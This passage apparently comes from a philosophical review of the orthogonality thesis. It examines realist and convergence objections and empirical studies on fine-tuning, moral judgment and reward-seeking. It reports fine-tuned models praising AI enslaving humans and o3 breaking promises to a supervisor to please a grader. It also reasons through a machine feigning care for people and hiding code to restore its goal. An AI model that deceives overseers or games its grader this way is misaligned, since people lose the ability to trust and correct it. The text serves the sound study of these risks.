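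The best evidence for Müller and Cannon's view is that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. They argue that if human intelligence makes this possible, a greater intelligence should be able to do it too.

Häggström attributes human flexibility about goals to confusion. In his view, people don't know clearly what their final goals are, if they have any, so they try out different ones and are easily influenced by those around them. A paperclip maximizer, by contrast, has a clear final goal. He says some of its closest human counterparts are drug addicts who rob their own mothers to pay for the next dose.

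Häggström's explanation fits some cases well. A lawyer who quits after realizing that she only ever wanted her parents' approval has learned something about a goal she already had. The explanation is less convincing for a slaveholder who comes to believe that slavery is wrong and frees the people he holds, though he loses a great deal by doing so. Realists would say that he has discovered a moral truth. Häggström could say that the slaveholder had cared about other people all along, but he gives no independent evidence for preferring that explanation. His reply therefore shows that goal revision need not be a sign of intelligence, but not that it is always confusion.

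Bostrom adds that people who decide to have a child may expect to value the child for its own sake later, even if they don't particularly like children now. They may already want to become someone who cares about another person in that way, or they may want the experience of being a parent. In either case, an existing goal explains why they accept the new one.

Dung offers two answers of his own. The first is that people's final goals might be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they do not revise. This is not very persuasive, since hunger strikers refuse food for a cause. The second, stronger answer is that the training of many AI systems may fix their final goals by a process independent of their reasoning, so intelligence and goals could be separate in machines even if they are not in people.

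The human example shows only that an intelligent agent can revise its final goals. Realists who oppose Russell have to show that sufficient intelligence makes an agent do so and that the new goals will be better, but intelligent people have also reasoned their way from decent goals to terrible ones.

### The man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. When Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would. He makes no mistake about the facts, but his preference still seems irrational.

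The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023) argues in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* that some goals are irrational in themselves. For example, he thinks a fully rational person would see that the day of the week is irrelevant to how bad a pain is. He argues that a machine vastly more intelligent than any human would similarly see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would change its goal. He gives moral realism about an 85% chance of being true and the orthogonality thesis a chance near 50%. If the thesis is certain to hold when realism is false, these figures imply about a 59% chance that it fails when realism is true (0.50 ÷ 0.85).

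Bostrom had discussed the same man in 2012. He takes no position on whether the man is irrational, but says the man need not be unintelligent, because he could be superb at predicting, planning and choosing means to his ends. This distinction protects the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom defines it, although realists can object that a machine with general intelligence would have more than those skills.

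The example also has a weakness that does not depend on how anyone defines intelligence. Parfit's man already cares about his own pain, and Tuesdays are an arbitrary exception to that concern. Reasoning can show him that he treats similar cases differently. A machine that has never cared about pain makes no such exception. If it removed every arbitrary distinction from its goal, it would still value paperclips. Bentham's Bulldog needs reasoning to give the machine a new concern, and Parfit's example does not show that reasoning can do this. To get from valuing one's own pleasure to valuing everyone's, the essay also relies on Parfit's argument that the distinction between oneself and others is arbitrary, which Bentham's Bulldog accepts is controversial.

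Bentham's Bulldog gives two answers to Bostrom's point about overriding desires. The first is that developers train AI systems and cannot program values into them directly. This makes a machine's desires harder to predict, but training could still give it a very strong desire for something bad. The second is that people have overcome instincts such as disgust by reflecting on them. This returns to the dispute over human goal revision, because people may have done so for the sake of something else they already valued.

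The essay quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on whether a machine could master moral philosophy to deceive people without ever using it to question its own goal: "I acknowledge that this is possible. I deny that it's trivial." Aaronson also argues that the scientists who supported the Nazis were mostly mediocre. Dung, in a summary of his paper, repeats the observation that few great scientists supported the regime. This observation is weak evidence that intelligence brings moral insight, because the Nazis dismissed and persecuted many leading scientists for being Jewish.

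Readers of the essay replied that knowing a norm is not the same as following it. One gave psychopaths as an example and argued that a machine built to discover true norms, but not to care about following them, would know the norms and go on doing bad things. The author answered that recognizing a goal as irrational can itself be motivating, but agreed with another reader that this is a further premise beyond the claim that moral truths exist.

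### A true morality might not favour people

As Danaher noted, the outcome would still depend on what the moral truth is. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) therefore adds another condition, that the true moral claims are good for humans when AIs apply them. In its example, an AI that follows Kant's ethics would have a duty not to lie to people or kill them, but would not necessarily care whether they flourished. A 2015 essay on Oxford University Press's blog speculates that a superintelligence might discover a cosmic purpose that transforms every rational agent's desires, and questions the assumption that the discovery would make it friendly to us.

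Müller and Cannon say some arguments support the proposition that "the extinction of humanity is ethically the best solution", and that a superintelligent being might come to accept it, though they do not advocate that position. Häggström gives a more concrete case, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. If the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize pleasure minus suffering, a machine that followed it would have strong reasons to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best arrangement for that purpose, so the machine would use our matter for something else. As a compromise, Bostrom suggests keeping the Milky Way for humans and giving up nearly all of the rest of the accessible universe.

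Bentham's Bulldog accepts that if killing us were objectively good, we ought to be willing to die. Even someone who agrees could not use the realist argument to reassure people that they will survive. Sekatskaya describes a milder conflict, in which a machine finds that its designers' values contradict the moral truth and has a duty to disobey the designers. Russell wants machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. If those preferences were wrong, a machine with truly good objectives would sometimes have to refuse to satisfy them.

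## Convergence replies and the evidence from trained models, 2020 to 2026

Someone who expects intelligent machines to have good goals can accept that a highly intelligent machine with bad goals is possible and still ask how likely it is. Very few possible strings of letters are English sentences, but the next page of an English novel will be in English because novelists don't pick letters at random. Developers don't pick goals at random either, so the huge number of bad goals a machine could have is no reason, by itself, to expect it to have one.

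The name "orthogonality thesis" encourages this mistake because many people read "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated". Few possible goals are compatible with human survival, so these readers may conclude that an advanced machine will almost certainly be dangerous.

Defenders of the thesis have also tended to attack the most extreme opposing view. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), defines convergence as the claim that all superintelligences designed by humans would have "one of a small set of goals", where "small" means smaller than the range of goals that people have now. He replies that designers who wanted a different goal would do all they could to stop their machine from converging. He also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions, such as what would happen if someone took a certain action. Anyone could connect it to a less intelligent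 machine with the goal of making paperclips. The machine would ask the oracle which of its options leads to the most paperclips, and together they would act like a superintelligence with that goal. Believers in convergence therefore have to say that nobody could ever build such an oracle.

These arguments work against convergence as Armstrong defines it, because a single determined designer could refute it. They are weak against the view that most machines will have good goals, since most designers are not trying to build a paperclip maximizer. Armstrong accepts that real designers will probably aim at a narrow range of goals, and says the thesis matters to them mainly as a warning that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

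Russell denies only that intelligence necessarily produces good goals, so he does not infer here that bad goals are likely because they are possible. He does make strong claims about likelihood elsewhere. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes him as saying that "all that is needed to assure catastrophe" is a highly competent machine and people who can't specify their preferences completely and correctly. But his reason is that people are bad at writing objectives, which is a separate point from orthogonality. That reason would be much less convincing if intelligent machines usually ended up with good goals despite their designers' mistakes, so the weaker forms of convergence still matter to his book.

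### Machines that need other people

Pinker agrees that reason alone doesn't supply moral goals, but in the Future of Life Institute conversation he added that it doesn't take much to get from reason to them. Once an agent's interests depend on how others treat it, it has to persuade them to treat it well. It can't do that by saying only its interests count because it is itself and they are not, since everyone else could say the same. It has to grant others whatever it claims for itself, which leads to something like the Golden Rule.

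This limits how an agent can defend itself more than it limits what the agent can want. A machine could make impartial arguments for as long as it needed people while caring only about paperclips. It could also get what it needs by paying, threatening or deceiving people. Pinker's argument would support convergence on good final goals only if the need to deal with others changed what the machine wants.

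In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe how this could happen. Like Russell, they assume that a rational agent judges a new goal by the goal it already has. They argue that it may still choose to change its goal if it cares how others will treat it and if they can see at least part of that goal. In one example, a machine promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it. Alice doesn't believe the promise, because she knows the machine will gain nothing by rewarding her once she has been nice. If the machine visibly rewrites itself to strongly dislike breaking its word, she will believe it, and the machine does better even by its old goal.

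This can reverse the earlier paperclip calculation. Suppose that people will supply more steel only to a machine that verifiably cares about them. If the machine keeps its goal, it can still make 1,000,000 paperclips with the steel it has, but rewriting its goal now yields 2,000,000 instead of 10,000, so a machine that counts only paperclips chooses to start caring about people.

A more intelligent machine is more likely to spot this opportunity, so its final goal would depend partly on its intelligence. Miller and colleagues conclude that the orthogonality thesis is false if it means that nearly every combination of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment. They accept that for nearly every combination there is some environment where it is possible, and Russell's reply requires only this weaker claim.

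The machine could do better still by pretending to care about people. Suppose it could collect the steel this way, then turn on its suppliers and make 5,000,000 paperclips. If people discover the deception, they will scrap it before it makes any. If its chance of fooling them is p, it expects 5,000,000 × p paperclips from pretending, which is more than 2,000,000 if p is above 0.4. So the argument depends on how well people can inspect a machine's goals. Even a real change might not last, because the machine could hide code that later restores its old goal.

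Goals that help a machine deal with others are not always kind. Miller and colleagues mention a taste for costly revenge, which deters attackers, and a refusal to accept less than $80 when two agents have to split $100. If many equally capable machines compete for scarce resources and can't agree to limit the competition, each has to give up nearly all of its original goal to keep up with the others. They might then converge on almost the same goal, but one suited to survival.

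A machine could also bargain away a good goal. In another example, a paperclip maximizer allies with a thumbtack maximizer, and each adopts a goal that gives equal weight to both products. They then meet a powerful machine whose goal is to make thumbtacks and eliminate paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its goal, and they agree because, by their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip. Each change was rational at the time, but the paperclip maximizer's goal is now to rid the universe of paperclips. Concern for people could disappear in the same way, unless the machine had also made itself unwilling to give it up.

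A machine is under less pressure to win others' trust as it needs them less. Miller and colleagues say that the full orthogonality thesis applies to a machine that is by far the most powerful agent. A machine that actually changed its goal while it was weak would have no reason to change it back once it was strong, so people would benefit from demanding early proof that its goals are good. But a machine that gained power quickly would never face that demand.

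### Values that come with learning

Mitchell objects to the idea that people could build a superintelligence and then insert a goal into it. She says that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the existence of a pure intelligence separate from goals and values. In people, intelligence is bound up with both, and with a sense of self and a particular culture. She thinks a generally intelligent machine would much more likely develop its goals through its own social and cultural upbringing.

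This is a good objection to Russell's comparison with a self-driving car that accepts any address. It is weaker support for convergence on good goals, because an upbringing can also produce bad values, and if people can't easily insert goals into a machine, they can't easily insert good ones either.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further and calls the separation of intelligence from values "biologically, psychologically and practically highly unrealistic". He starts from the frame problem, which is that no agent can examine everything that might be relevant to a decision. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. To act at all, an agent must ignore nearly every option, and Heylighen argues that its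 values determine which ones deserve attention.

In his view, large language models solve this problem by learning from human writing which continuations are plausible, and absorb human values in the process. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly write something like "wrong". If asked to design a system that maximizes paperclip production, it will not suggest using human bodies as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

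The frame problem doesn't show that an intelligent agent's values must be good. Chess programs can't examine 10⁸⁸ sequences either, but they beat every human player, and their only goal is to win. They estimate which positions look promising and ignore the rest. A program for suicide chess would need different estimates but could learn them by the same method. An intelligent agent needs some way to decide what is relevant, but those decisions can serve almost any final goal.

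Heylighen's point about human writing is stronger, because it applies to the machines companies are building. But predicting text is only part of how companies train them. They also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour no human author would have written. Heylighen accepts that pressure to maximize a single measure encourages reward hacking, though he thinks only a misguided company would build a machine that pursues only one.

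### Do larger models judge more as people do?

If machines acquire values as they learn, models that learn more should match human moral judgments more closely. Two studies tested this with the Moral Machine, a survey in which people made 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The scenarios vary nine factors, including the number of people at risk, their ages and whether they are crossing legally. For each factor, researchers calculate how much it changes the chance of being spared. In the human data, for example, being a person instead of a pet raises that chance by about 0.6. The nine numbers form a profile, and the distance between a model's profile m and the human profile h is D = √Σ(mᵢ − hᵢ)², so a lower D means closer agreement.

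In the earlier study, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), bin Ahmad and Takemoto tested 52 models. Among the open-source models, larger ones tended to be closer to people, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance from people. The versions of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had distances of 0.7 to 0.8, while most of the smaller versions were above 1.

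Newer models were not reliably closer to human preferences. The distance for the 8-billion-parameter Llama doubled from 0.8 to 1.6 between versions 3 and 3.1. OpenAI's GPT-4 models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, but most of the later GPT-4o and o1 models scored 0.9 to 1.0. Models also exaggerated human preferences. GPT-4 nearly always chose to save people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, with effects above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for humans.

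Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the test to 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Distance from the human profile was proportional to model size to the power −0.10, so a model ten times larger was about 21% closer. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times larger. Size accounted for about half of the variation in distance. Models that reason at length before they answer were also closer, and the difference was greater among smaller models.

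Both studies measure agreement with average human opinion, which can differ from what is right. The human profile favours people of high social status over people of low status by about 0.3, so a model that treated them equally would get a worse score. The models are also choosing between two outcomes in a hypothetical accident, so a paperclip maximizer that wanted to seem trustworthy could match the human profile exactly.

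Myers and Everett accept that more capable models tend to agree more with human moral intuitions, but they attribute most of this correlation to deliberate safety work, such as training models on people's ratings of their answers. They say capable models without this training don't show the same agreement. Takemoto's results can't rule out this explanation, because he mostly chose models that companies had already trained to follow instructions or hold conversations. Adding release dates to the analysis did not improve the fit, which is slight evidence against better training methods explaining the trend. But 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, and a release date is a poor measure of safety training. A better test would compare large and small models with and without safety training.

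### What 6,000 pieces of insecure code did

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, gave GPT-4o a small amount of extra training on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no comment or explanation. After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. In response to questions unrelated to programming, it also said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave harmful advice. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned in this way, compared with none from the original model.

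Further experiments suggest that the code alone did not cause the change. The researchers trained other models on the same flawed code but had the user ask for it, for instance for a lesson on security. Those models did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code. Betley and colleagues think the apparent intent behind the answers matters. A model that learns to slip flaws into the code of unsuspecting users may be learning to behave like someone who wishes them harm.

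This result supports Mitchell and Heylighen in one respect, because trainers could not adjust the model's values and its programming habits independently. It also counts against the hope that values learned from human writing will stay good. GPT-4o had learned from a vast amount of that writing and had been through OpenAI's safety training, but 6,000 examples were enough to change its behaviour on many unrelated subjects. Human writing also describes cruel and dishonest people, and a model that can imitate decent authors can imitate those people too.

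Greater capability did not make models less prone to the change. Weaker recent models gave almost no misaligned answers, while the more recent GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time. More capable models may generalize more broadly from their training, in which case good examples might also have broader effects. The link with capability is uncertain, though, because other researchers produced the effect with different training data in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters.

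Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal. Most of GPT-4o's answers to the selected questions were still not misaligned. The model had not become a machine like the paperclip maximizer, which pursues one bad objective. The experiment shows how easily training can spoil a capable model's conduct, but it is weaker evidence about what final goal, if any, such a model has.

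### Siding with the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually another program, scores a model's outputs. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend will behave the same as one whose goal is to score well, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the study of OpenAI's o3 that Rogero describes.

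The researchers took copies of o3 from different stages of a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. They then trained two copies from each stage on invented documents. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set said the reverse. They did not put these claims in the model's instructions because the model might have disbelieved them or recognized a test. In one task, each copy had promised something to a supervisor and could finish its work only by breaking the promise.

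| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. This might be because it had absorbed the documents better, so a second set of tests is important. These used harmless preferences about programming style, such as which kind of quotation marks to use. When the grader's preferences in the documents conflicted with those of users or developers, later versions sided with the grader more, on average across 14 programming evaluations. Training made little difference when the conflict was between two other parties. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

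Højmark and colleagues also studied gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose parameters are public. On average, changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points. In a version trained to cheat on tests, the shift was 86 points.

Nobody at OpenAI wrote pleasing the grader into o3's objective. The researchers suggest that tracking the grader earns high scores on many tasks, so training tends to strengthen it. Russell emphasizes a different route to a bad goal, in which people write down the wrong objective. Even a grader that always rewarded the right behaviour could produce a model that cares about the grader's approval, because training can't penalize a motive that never affects the score.

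The study does not show that intelligence causes reward-seeking, since the same training affected both the model's abilities and its motives. Myers and Everett's caution applies in reverse, because different training might have made the model both more capable and more honest. The study also tested different versions of o3 from the one OpenAI released. But the results count against the idea that a model's values improve by themselves as it becomes more capable.

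The tests also can't show whether o3 wanted the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Either way, its good behaviour has the same weakness as that of a machine that is fair to people only while it needs them. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but that belief gives it no reason to be honest where it expects no grader.
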